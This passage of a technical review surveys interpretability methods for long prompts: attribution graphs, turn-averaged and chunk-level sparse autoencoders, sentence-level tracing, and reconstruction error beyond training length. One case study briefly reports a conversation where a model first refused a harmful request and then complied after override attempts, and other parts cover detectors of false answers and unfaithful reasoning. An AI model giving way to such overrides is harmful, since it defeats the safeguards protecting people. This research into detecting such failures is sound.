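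*ADAG* automates both the grouping and the labelling of neurons. It groups neurons that respond to the same prompt tokens and have similar effects on the output. One language model proposes descriptions for each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from each description. For eight groups from a circuit that answers "Austin" when asked about Dallas, the best automatic descriptions of what activated the groups scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for an expert's. The best automatic descriptions of the groups' effects on the output scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's.

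Arora and colleagues also tested the groups by switching them off. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. This is a well-known circuit on a very short prompt. For a long document, the labelling model would have to read the text with the relevant tokens highlighted, once for every group. That would take a lot of computing, but far less than 11 years of a person's time.

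### What the graph leaves out

In the Aunt Sally example from the first section, an attention head at the second "Aunt" attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt", which is "Sally", and copies it. Researchers call this an induction head. The mechanism is simple, but the attribution graph shows nothing about the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". As Ameisen and colleagues point out, earlier methods could explain this in small models, so attribution graphs are a step backward in this respect.

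The mechanism in their second example is harder to guess. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. In the graph, the answer "B" came from a feature that is active on text after "(b)", but the graph didn't show how the model selected 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial. The features probably direct attention to the right option, but the researchers could only guess at the details.

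The limits of frozen attention matter more when a model has to find something in a long text. If one sentence in a 100,000-token contract contains a price, the model has to find that sentence before it can copy the number. A graph with frozen attention takes this selection as given. It can confirm that the price came from a particular sentence, but it cannot explain why the model selected that sentence over a similar one in an outdated appendix.

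Pruning makes the omission worse. If a feature only helps an attention head find the right sentence, the graph has no edge for that effect, so the feature's influence score may be zero. If it is, the adaptive search does not explore the feature, and pruning removes it. In the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" had very little influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns.

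The usual checks don't reveal the problem either. When Ameisen and colleagues suppress features to test a graph, they keep the attention patterns from the original run. The direct edges are then almost certain to pass, because the graph and the test use the same fixed weights. The test is informative only about effects that go through other features. To find out whether a feature affects attention, a researcher has to let the model recompute its attention patterns after suppressing it.

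Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features, so a researcher trying to explain an invented answer may need to know why a "can't answer" feature was inactive. Including every inactive feature would increase the example model's graph from 100 nodes per position to about a million. Ameisen and colleagues instead compared prompts about a known person and an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and focused on features that were active in at least one of the two. For a long document, this comparison requires a second version of the text, with the same difficulties as in activation patching.

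### Explaining attention with pairs of features

As in ACC++, a head's score for an earlier token is aᵀΩb, where a and b are the vectors at the attending token and the earlier one. If each vector is a sum of features, the score becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ Ω dⱼ),

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of the features at the two positions, and dᵢ and dⱼ are their decoder vectors. Each term belongs to a pair of features. For Aunt Sally, one would expect a large term for a feature that represents "Aunt" at the attending token and a feature at "Sally" that represents "the previous word was Aunt". Neither feature can raise the score without the other, so the program has to consider pairs. Ameisen and colleagues name the resulting quadratic growth as the main drawback of this approach.

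Halfway up the example model, about 50 features have written to the residual stream at each position, so each head has about 2,500 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. This count leaves out reconstruction errors and anything that earlier heads moved to these positions.

| Attention scores to explain at 100,000 tokens | Terms |
|---|---|
| One head, one pair of tokens | 2,500 |
| One head, the last token and every earlier token | 250 million |
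| All 1,024 heads, the last token and every earlier token | 256 billion |
| All heads, all pairs of tokens | 13 quadrillion |

The last row has too many terms to store, as they would take up about 51,000 TB at 4 bytes each. But few researchers would need all of them. A program could choose the 25 earlier tokens with the largest weights for the last token and break down only those scores, which takes 64 million terms for all heads. In a model that selects 2,048 tokens per query, the count in the third row falls to about 5 billion terms, although the selection then needs an explanation too.

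Breaking down only the largest attention scores can leave out part of the explanation. The softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores, so a high score for the right sentence explains why it was selected only if the competing sentences scored lower. With 100,000 tokens, there may be thousands of competitors. The selection may also depend on several heads, each of which looks unremarkable on its own.

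Other researchers have started to add attention to the graphs. Hanna and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kamath and colleagues that uses SAEs on attention or the residual stream to capture the features that graphs with frozen attention miss. Hanna and colleagues would like to add attribution from attention patterns to circuit-tracer, and Arora and colleagues leave adding it to neuron graphs for future work. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training a sparse replacement for the attention layers, which might reduce the number of pairs and combine work that the model spreads over several heads.

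## Replacing tokens with longer spans

The graphs in the previous section have a separate node for every feature at every token where it is active, so they keep growing even when a prompt only repeats itself. Several groups have tried larger units, such as a whole message in a conversation, a chunk of a few hundred tokens, or a sentence. Larger units make the graphs smaller but can lose detail.

### One set of features for a whole turn

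In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson describe turn-averaged SAEs. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model. For a turn of n tokens, the program averages the residual stream vectors of one layer,

h̄ = (1/n) Σ hₜ,

and passes h̄ to an SAE of the usual form. Training minimizes ‖h̄ − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction. With 128 active features per vector, a turn has 128 active features whether it is 10 tokens long or 10,000. A per-token SAE would produce 1,280 feature activations for the short turn and 1.28 million for the long one.

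Averaging favours whatever the tokens have in common. If a reply is apologetic throughout, the tone contributes to nearly every token's vector and keeps its full strength in the average, while a name that occurs once in 200 tokens keeps only 1/200 of its strength. Since the SAE can use only 128 features, its error falls most when those features represent subject, style and tone.

Der, Kamath and Thompson give the example of a model that answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the right answer is 88). The most active per-token features were about digits and arithmetic. The most active turn-averaged feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles, which is more useful to someone looking for mistakes.

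They trained their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features. The turn-averaged SAE trained on 4.7 million averages in three passes over the data, so there were about 1.6 million different turns. The per-token SAE trained on 266 million tokens, which implies an average turn of about 170 tokens.

An SAE trained on single tokens is a poor substitute for one trained on averages. Its normalized error was 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on averaged input. A nested SAE can handle both. All its features together reconstruct single tokens, and the first half of them must also reconstruct the turn average on their own. The training loss adds the two errors with equal weight. The error on single tokens rises only slightly, from 0.162 to 0.167.

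An SAE's error also depends on which turns it was trained on. In a layer about 80% of the way up the model, an SAE trained only on the model's replies had an error of 0.088 on replies but 0.272 on user messages. Training on both reduced the error on user messages to 0.101 and left the error on replies unchanged. Long documents normally arrive in the user's message, so an SAE trained only on replies is a bad choice for them.

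Training on long spans would take a lot of compute, because each span provides only one training vector. Running the example model on 1.6 million texts of 100,000 tokens would take about 3,700 H100 hours, roughly what training the Gemma 2 9B transcoder is estimated to take. Researchers therefore have to train on short spans and hope that the features still work on long ones.

### Describing a text and recognizing it

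Der, Kamath and Thompson tested how well a turn's features describe it. For per-token features, they had to combine the activations from all positions into one list. They ranked the features by either total or maximum activation over the turn, and did the same for nested features.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick the turn from ten candidates. In another, it read a summary of the turn with 24 fields, including topic, tone and intended audience, and chose which of two feature lists described the turn more completely. It also ranked all five lists at once. The researchers also measured completeness without a judge, using a model that turns text into vectors to compare each field of the summary with the three closest feature descriptions.

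| Feature list | Picked the right turn out of ten | Pairwise comparisons won | Average rank out of five | Similarity to the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token, strongest activation | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, strongest activation | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

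Per-token features were best for recognizing a text, since one unusual word is often enough to tell it from nine others. Turn-averaged features gave the most complete description on all three measures. Their 87.9% win rate somewhat overstates the advantage, however, because it is an average over four opponents and includes easy wins against the nested lists. Anthropic reports a 77% win rate against per-token features alone.

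The nested SAE probably did badly because of how the researchers used it. About 99% of the features at the top of its summed list came from the half trained on averages, so it was in effect a turn-averaged SAE with half as many features. Its results also differed between measures, since its summed list came second on similarity to the summary but lost most of its judged comparisons.

The judge's choices depended on whether the researchers wrote the first words of its reply, a common way to get answers in a fixed format. When they did this with Sonnet 4.6, turn-averaged features won 49.1% of comparisons, about what random choices would give. When they didn't, turn-averaged features won 83.1% in the same set of tests. The smaller model Haiku 4.5 reacted the opposite way, with 82.7% when the researchers started its reply and 62.7% otherwise. Three of the four setups favour turn-averaged features,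 and so does the measure without a judge, so the direction of the result is fairly reliable, but its size is uncertain.

### Documents 150 times as long as the training turns

A turn-averaged SAE can process a document of any length because an average has the same number of entries however many tokens go into it. Der, Kamath and Thompson tried this on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a set of long-context tasks, treating each as a single turn. They published results for two of them, a 26,920-token financial document and a 30,023-token computer graphics paper.

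For the financial document, the turn-averaged SAE found features for macroeconomics, investment funds, company earnings and stock advice. The per-token list had no feature for macroeconomics. For the graphics paper, the turn-averaged list included computer graphics and machine learning research, neither of which was in the per-token list.

This result is promising, but the evidence is limited. The researchers picked the two documents by hand from a pool of about 50, and the model has only 7 billion parameters. They also counted some loose matches, such as a feature labelled "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations" for the graphics paper, which is about drawing grass in real time. The SAE was trained only on the model's replies, which may explain why so many of its labels mention advice and explanations.

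A reader could also learn what the test required from a document's first page. Knowing that a document is about finance does not explain why a model gave a particular answer to a question about it. A prompt that contains a contract, an email thread and a code repository would be harder still, because its average would mix all three. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in *Circuits Updates* like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

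### How averaging hides a brief signal

Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, show what happens to individual features when a program averages token vectors. If zₜ is a feature's activation at token t, its contribution to the average depends only on

z̄ = (1/n) Σ zₜ.

Over a span of 100 tokens, a feature with an activation of 1 on every token has the same average z̄ as a feature with an activation of 100 on a single token. Rare features hardly affect the average unless their activations are extremely large.

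Suppose a 10,000-token contract mentions a penalty once. A penalty feature that activates at 50 on that token and 0 everywhere else has an average of 0.005 over the contract. A feature for legal language that activates at 2 on half the tokens has an average of 1. An SAE that keeps about 128 features would almost certainly drop the penalty feature, even if the model's answer depends on it.

Keeping more features would not necessarily help. Even on unrelated tokens, the residual stream varies a little in the direction of the penalty feature. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from token to token, averaging n tokens reduces the standard deviation to 1/√n, but the penalty signal falls faster, to 50/n.

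| Tokens in the average | Penalty signal | Random variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The penalty is easy to detect in a span of 100 tokens but cannot be distinguished from noise at 10,000. Neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other, so real variation would shrink more slowly than in the table, and the penalty would become undetectable at shorter spans.

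The loss can be severe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a linear detector averaging over all tokens missed 14% of its targets in short prompts but 99% in prompts of around a million tokens.

A safer method is to run a per-token dictionary and then record each feature's strongest activation in the span. The penalty feature has a value of 50 however long the span is. This requires encoding every token, which takes relatively little compute on a long prompt.

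*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides some evidence that the order matters. It tests detectors that use a model's internal vectors to recognize false answers. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over all tokens did worse than averaging in nine of twelve settings, but the maximum did better in all twelve when the detector first computed learned features for each token. With Llama 3.3 70B on trivia questions, computing features first raised the chance that a detector using the maximum would rate a false answer as more suspicious than a true one from 88.0% to 93.7%. Averaging gave about 91% either way.

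Maximums don't summarize a long span, because in a text of 10,000 tokens a large share of the 32,768 features will probably be active somewhere. A list of the active features would include the penalty, but also thousands of features that were active once for no important reason. A researcher can still use the list to check for a feature chosen in advance.

### Shorter spans and a different target

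Averaging over shorter spans avoids some of this loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They used a billion tokens of general text, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and dictionaries of 65,536 features with about 128 active per chunk.

Their simplest version, Mean-Chunk, works like a turn-averaged SAE. To find out how many of its features represent ideas and not just wording, they sampled 1,000 at random and looked at ten texts that strongly activated each. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of its ten texts shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. Of the Mean-Chunk features, 34.8% met this standard, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE.

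The difference was larger on reasoning texts. Models often write "wait" when they abandon one approach and try another, so a per-token feature can detect the word instead of the change. With such cues removed, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the changes, while each of the two per-token dictionaries detected less than 5%.

Wang and colleagues point out, however, that an average still contains surface details, and an SAE trained to reconstruct it is rewarded for reproducing them. In a chunk of 32 tokens, a single word makes up 3% of the average. Their second version, Cross-Chunk, therefore reads one chunk and predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk in the same document. The first chunk's topic is usually useful for this prediction, unlike its exact words.

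When matching passages from the same document that had few words in common, Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best per-token dictionary. A third version, Joint-Chunk, uses all its features to reconstruct the chunk and only the first half of them to predict the neighbour, much like the nested SAE.

Cross-Chunk would be a poor choice for finding the penalty in the contract, because a fact that appears in only one chunk doesn't help predict the next chunk. It is better suited to tracking the subject through a long document.

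None of these experiments tests long prompts. Wang and colleagues ran the model on each chunk separately and restarted the position count every time, so no vector contained information from more than 512 tokens. In a real prompt, the vectors in a chunk also contain information from tokens 50,000 positions earlier. An average of those vectors may differ considerably from the ones in training.

### Graphs with turns as nodes

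Der, Kamath and Thompson also used their features to build attribution graphs. A node represents a feature in one layer for a whole turn. They trained SAEs on four layers of the Qwen model, at about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its depth. A conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens in total then has at most

10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120

feature nodes, compared with 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 if every token has its own. The saving equals the average number of tokens per turn, which is 25 here but would be much greater for long documents.

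The weight of the edge from feature A in an earlier turn to feature B in a later one is

W(A→B) = (1/n) Σ αₜ (d · gₜ),

where n is the number of tokens in A's turn, αₜ is A's activation at token t, d is A's decoder direction, and gₜ is the gradient of B's average input with respect to the residual stream at token t. The product d · gₜ measures how strongly a small push in A's direction at that token would affect B.

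For a turn-averaged feature, αₜ is the same at every token. If a turn has three tokens where d · gₜ is 0.6, 0 and 0.3, the mean is 0.3, so a turn-averaged feature with an activation of 4 has an edge of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A per-token feature could have the same average activation by being active at 12 on just one token. Its edge would be 2.4 if that is the first token and 0 if it is the second, but the turn-averaged graph would show 1.2 in both cases.

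Dividing by n keeps long turns from dominating the graph, but it may understate their effect when spans differ greatly in length. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over a document, each token has a small effect, but together they can have a large one. The formula averages these effects instead of adding them up, so the same total effect gives an edge 1,000 times smaller for a document of 50,000 tokens than for a question of 50. Cutting the document into spans of similar length would avoid this.

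Unlike in transcoder graphs, the edges are only estimates for small changes, because the SAEs don't replace the MLPs between the four layers.

The smaller graph still requires gradients through the whole text, with one backward pass for every target, as in the token-level graphs of Hanna and Ameisen. If a program cuts a prompt of 100,000 tokens into 100 spans and has SAEs on four layers of the example model, the graph has 51,200 feature nodes, and the 38,400 above the lowest SAE layer can be targets. At 17 seconds for a backward pass through the full text and every layer, this would take about 180 H100 hours. Most passes cover only part of the text and part of the model, so the actual total might be closer to 30 hours.

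That is much less than the 1,500 hours for a complete token-level graph, but more than the one to six hours for a graph capped at 7,500 features. The main saving is in storage. The edge matrix takes up about 10 GB, compared with 400 GB for the capped token-level graph, and is small enough to prune and search on an ordinary computer.

### Two case studies

For the first case study, the researchers wrote a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) with 12 paragraphs and treated each paragraph as a turn. They asked eight questions, each of which should make the model rely on one paragraph. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" should draw on the instruction to show all steps in mathematics. For each question, they measured how much of the system prompt's influence came from the expected paragraph, and compared this with that paragraph's share for a neutral request.

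The right paragraph gained influence in all eight cases, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The mathematics paragraph, for example, had 6.2% of the influence with the neutral request and gained 0.8 points. Per-token and nested features gave almost the same results, so averaging did little harm here. A researcher who didn't already know the right paragraph could easily miss a gain of less than one point, such as the marine biology paragraph's rise from 13.8% to 14.1% for the question about coral reef fish.

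The second case study was a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a harmful request, then complied, and finally wrote repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers traced the strongest edges backward from the final output by hand. They went from a feature for repetitive text to one for attempts to override safety rules, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns.

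With per-token features, the trace led instead to chemical names and the data format JSON, which made little sense. The turn-averaged version is easier to understand, but it may still be wrong, since it comes from a single conversation and a subgraph that the researchers assembled manually. Suppressing the override feature and checking whether the repetition stops would be a stronger test.

### Do the edges predict real effects?

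To test the edges more generally, Der, Kamath and Thompson used 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. For each of the 40 strongest edges in each graph, they added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn and measured the change in the target feature's input. They did this with three types of SAE, for a total of 36,000 tests.

In every graph, the effect had the predicted sign in at least 95% of tests. Its size also correlated with the edge weight, but less well for turn-averaged features than for the other two types. The tests favoured a gradient-based estimate, since they covered only the strongest edges and used a fairly small change. Even so, the correlations weakened as conversations got longer. The researchers attribute this to indirect and nonlinear effects, which build up over more text and which the gradient leaves out. If the trend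 continues, edges in a graph for a long document will be less reliable than those in a graph for a short conversation.

They also calculated two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced for token-level graphs. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than reconstruction errors, with more weight given to influential nodes. Replacement is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features.

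Nested features scored highest on both, followed by per-token features and then turn-averaged features, for conversations of every length. The judge's ranking for completeness of description was nearly the reverse, with turn-averaged features first and nested features last. Features that describe what a turn is about can therefore leave out much of what the model uses to produce its output. With turn-averaged features, everything that varies from token to token within a turn ends up in the reconstruction error.

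The nested SAE looks like the better choice for explaining a specific answer, because it keeps token-level features alongside the general ones. Its scores and those of the other types rose with conversation length, but the researchers don't know why. One possibility they suggest is that prompt tokens account for a smaller share of the influence in longer conversations. The rise is therefore not good evidence that the graphs would be more complete at 100,000 tokens.

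### Tracing one sentence at a time

Models that reason in writing produce long texts that divide naturally into sentences. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on sentence activations, so each feature has to represent a broad type of reasoning. These features can sort the steps in a long argument, but 50 are far too few to explain the content of any one step.

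Attribution graphs can provide more detail. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) built a graph for each reasoning step of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from the graph's properties. On arithmetic problems, the classifier gave a wrong step a higher error score than a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. In one example, the model multiplied before it had finished an addition. When the researchers switched off a single multiplication feature, the model solved the problem correctly. They consider the method too computationally intensive for practical use.

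Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce the computing cost by tracing only selected tokens. They aim to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In each sentence, they discard the tokens the model was most certain about. They replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. The tokens with the highest combined scores for uncertainty and effect go into the graph. They then trace back from the last of these tokens, including only features at the selected positions.

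Compared with the method of Zhao and colleagues, the selective method traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens and used 48% to 55% less peak memory. On an 80 GB GPU, full tracing ran out of memory on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the selective method was faster and more accurate, scoring 78% compared with 68% on factual questions and 77% compared with 63% on algebra. These scores are for the whole detector, which also compares the graphs with the model's internal vectors for each sentence, so they aren't evidence that the smaller graphs are better explanations.

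This approach could scale to long texts better than turn-level graphs. All the sources are in the same sentence as the target, and information can only pass from a source to the target through the tokens between them. With the attention patterns fixed, the backward pass therefore only needs to cover that sentence, even if 100,000 tokens come before it. Choosing the tokens takes extra runs, but these can reuse the key-value cache and generate only the rest of a sentence.

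The saving comes from ignoring everything before the sentence. Shen and colleagues afterwards link each sentence to the next and to later ones with similar representations, but they don't trace any influence between them. If a model reads a long contract and writes "The penalty is therefore 5%", the graph can show how the words in that sentence relate to each other, but not which clause of the contract the number came from.

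A researcher could add features from earlier passages that received a lot of attention. The 25 blocks that STREAM might keep for such a sentence contain 800 tokens and about 80,000 active features in the example model, a manageable number of sources. However, the backward pass would then have to reach the earliest of those blocks, which could be near the start of the contract.

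## Reconstruction beyond the training context length

Feature-based explanations need a dictionary that can reconstruct the model's vectors at every position in the prompt. Researchers train dictionaries on short windows, mainly because long windows give less varied data and take more compute. Training on windows of 1,024 tokens therefore covers only the first 1% of the positions in a 100,000-token prompt, and the first 0.1% in a million-token prompt.

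### Measuring error at each position

Researchers usually express reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). At position t, it is

FVU(t) = E‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² / E‖hₜ − h̄‖²,

where hₜ is the model's vector at that position, ĥₜ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average vector, and E stands for an average over many texts. Perfect reconstruction scores 0. A dictionary that always output the average vector would score 1, so a dictionary with a score above 1 does more harm than good.

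A high number of active features can also indicate a problem, since a vector unlike those in the training data may activate many features that don't belong there. The Gemma Scope dictionaries of Lieberum and colleagues let this number vary from token to token. But the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* keep at most 50 or 100 features per token, depending on the version, so wrong features can replace the right ones without raising the count.

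A more practical measure is the rise in the model's loss when one layer's activations are replaced with their reconstructions at every position. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.1 means that this probability fell by about 10%. The measure shows whether the reconstructions left out information that mattered for prediction, but not at which positions they did so. Later layers attend to the reconstructed vectors of all earlier tokens, so a bad reconstruction at position 5 can raise the loss at position 500.

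Some papers report the percentage of loss recovered relative to setting the activations to zero, which makes almost any dictionary look good. Gao and colleagues found that their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% by this measure. But with the SAE's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

High reconstruction error can have different causes at late positions inside the training window and at positions beyond it. If a dictionary trains on a billion tokens in windows of 1,024, it sees about a million examples of position 900 but none of position 1,100. High error at position 900 means that the vectors there are hard to reconstruct, while high error at position 1,100 may instead mean that the dictionary has learned something that doesn't carry over to positions outside the window.

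The type of text can also confound comparisons between early and late positions, because only long documents have very late positions. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs raised the loss least on mathematics exercises and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. If a researcher compared position 500 in web pages with position 50,000 in books, part of any difference would come from the type of text. Comparing early and late positions in the same documents reduces this problem, although a book's last chapter may still differ from its first.

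### Error inside the window

Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct even within their 64-token windows. They suggest that the residual stream contains more features at later positions because more text precedes them.

Lieberum and colleagues measured SAE error at each position of 1,024-token texts. They used separate SAEs, each with 131,072 features, for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. All three errors started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. The attention error was almost flat after about 100 tokens, while the residual stream error levelled off more gradually. The MLP error peaked near the tenth token and then fell slightly.

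Their explanation is that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to use, while much of what MLPs do involves short phrases. The curves looked similar for other layers, models and dictionary sizes. The rise in loss was too noisy to show much about how it varied with position, though it seemed slightly smaller at the first few tokens.

*AdaptiveK* (2025) reports an even flatter curve for an SAE that adjusts its number of active features to the complexity of the text. The training texts were 1,024 tokens long. At six positions from 10 to 1,000, the cosine similarity between the original vector and its reconstruction stayed between 0.954 and 0.957. Even if the reconstructions were scaled optimally, 8% to 9% of the original vector's squared length would remain unexplained at every position.

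These results suggest that a token's late position alone is a minor problem as long as the dictionary was trained on positions that late. But dictionaries also learn features that track position. In Gao and colleagues' SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the two most frequently active features were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger towards the end of the window, while the other was active on about 35% and was strongest near the beginning. Both were learned only from positions up to 64, so their behaviour at position 1,000 is unknown.

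### GPT-2 small beyond position 128

In 2024, researchers stress-tested a public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The SAEs had been trained on windows of 128 tokens, and the researchers tested them on 100,000 tokens of web text in windows of 1,024 tokens, the longest that GPT-2 accepts.

The reconstruction error and the number of active features changed gradually up to position 128, then rose sharply. The model's loss with the reconstructions in place also rose, so the reconstructions were missing information the model used. Layers 1 to 4 were worst affected. The SAE at the input to the first layer failed almost as soon as the training window ended, while one at the end of the model worked fairly well until about position 200.

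The researchers checked whether the vectors were simply longer at late positions and found that they were slightly shorter. They also excluded the first token, whose activations are much larger than those of the other tokens.

Two reading tests gave similar results. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a fairly short passage, replacing activations in early layers hardly reduced GPT-2's accuracy, while replacing them in late layers reduced it a lot. On the Children's Book Test, which has longer passages, results were poor for early layers and tolerable for late ones. A researcher who chose a layer using short prompts could therefore choose one of the worst for longer prompts.

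The problem first came to light when Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, evaluated the same SAEs on texts of any length and found much higher losses than their creator had reported. When Marks restricted the test to 128 tokens, his results matched the creator's. He suggested that developers might report the loss for both the training length and arbitrary lengths, since people who download an SAE will use it on whatever text they have.

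### Why Pythia's dictionary held up

Marks ran the same test on his own dictionary for layer 1 of Pythia-70M, another small open model. This dictionary had also been trained on texts of at most 128 tokens, but it showed no such deterioration on longer ones.

He offered two possible reasons. The first is how the models encode position. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the vector of the token at that position before the first layer. Pythia, like most current models, uses rotary encoding. Each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Rotary encoding doesn't add position information directly to the residual stream.

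The second possible reason is the training data. Marks had used texts of varying length, padding short ones on the left to reach 128 tokens, but he didn't know how this might help. The two dictionaries differ in both respects and belong to different models, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters.

A later study of GPT-2 small supports the first explanation, at least for the input to layer 0. There the residual stream is the sum h = e + pₜ, where e is the token's vector and pₜ is the vector for position t, so researchers could test the SAE on every combination of token and position, roughly 51 million. About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 features were positional, and most of these responded to a range of neighbouring positions, whose vectors are very similar.

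Beyond position 128, the SAE receives values of pₜ that were absent from its training data, and it has no features for them. Positional features for early positions became active at much later ones. Features for particular tokens also became unreliable. For example, one that normally responds to arrows such as "->" became active on the fragment "leep". The reconstruction was worse than a random vector with about the same norm as h, which has an expected squared error of about 2‖h‖², twice the error from outputting zero.

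The number of active features rises in this situation, plausibly because the encoder compares the input with every feature's direction, and a new vector will match some of them by chance. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 entries. If the 24,576 feature directions were random, a new vector of length 1 would have a dot product above 0.08 with about 300 of them. An increase this small can activate a feature that was just below its threshold.

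Position vectors are a less convincing explanation for later layers. The vectors at the input to layer 0 are about ten times shorter than those in later layers, so pₜ is only a small part of what the later SAEs reconstruct. The model may turn pₜ into other signals that also differ from the SAEs' training data, but the stress test didn't examine this.

Even in models with rotary encoding, the residual stream contains information about position. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a token's position from its residual stream vector about halfway through the model. In seven models with rotary encoding, the prediction accounted for 92% to 97% of the variation on new articles. Without one unusual direction that often marks the first token, it still accounted for 68% to 95%.

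The texts in this experiment were at most 128 tokens long, so models may represent positions in the thousands differently. But if they do track the logarithm of position, the step from token 1,000 to token 1,000,000 is as large as the step from token 1 to token 1,000. Rotary encoding is a good reason to expect reconstruction to decline more gently than in GPT-2, but it doesn't rule out a decline.

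### How a few huge vectors distort the average

Delisle and Tan mainly study a different problem, which affects any comparison between short and long texts. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens, most often the first. Early MLPs write these values, which turn those tokens into attention sinks for later heads. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others.

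Error measures use squared lengths, so a vector ten times as long as the others counts 100 times as much. One such vector makes up 44% of the total squared length in a window of 128 tokens, but less than 5% in a window of 2,049. The average error can therefore change with window length even if the reconstruction of every ordinary token stays the same.

Massive activations lie mostly along a single direction, so Delisle and Tan split the error into two parts:

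FVU = w × FVU₁ + (1 − w) × FVU₂.

Here w is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, FVU₁ is the error along that direction, and FVU₂ is the error in all other directions. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so FVU ≈ (1 − w) × FVU₂. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.9%. The SAE appeared to explain 99.96% of the variance, but it missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, which carry nearly all the information about the text.

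Delisle and Tan then tested a public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M on windows of three lengths, with about 100,000 tokens in each test.

| Window length | Variance along the dominant direction | Total error | Error in all other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 88% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 tokens | 67% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 tokens | 33% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The total error rises fivefold on longer texts because the share of tokens with massive activations shrinks, not because reconstruction gets worse. The error in the other directions falls slightly.

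The measured variances fit this explanation well. At 128 tokens, the variance along the dominant direction is 7.1 times the variance in all other directions combined. If each window had the same number of massive activations regardless of its length, this ratio would fall to 1.8 at 512 tokens and 0.4 at 2,049. The actual ratios are 2.0 and 0.5.

The experiment also supports Marks's result on Pythia. In the longest windows, three quarters of the tokens come after position 512. If reconstruction had failed markedly there, the average error in the other directions would have risen, but it fell. However, Delisle and Tan made the longest windows by joining separate texts, so a token at position 1,500 might have been near the start of a new article. The experiment therefore tests late positions, but not the accumulated context of a single long document.

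Leaving out the first token is a common precaution, and in some models it is enough.

| Model, 128-token texts | Variance along the dominant direction, all tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

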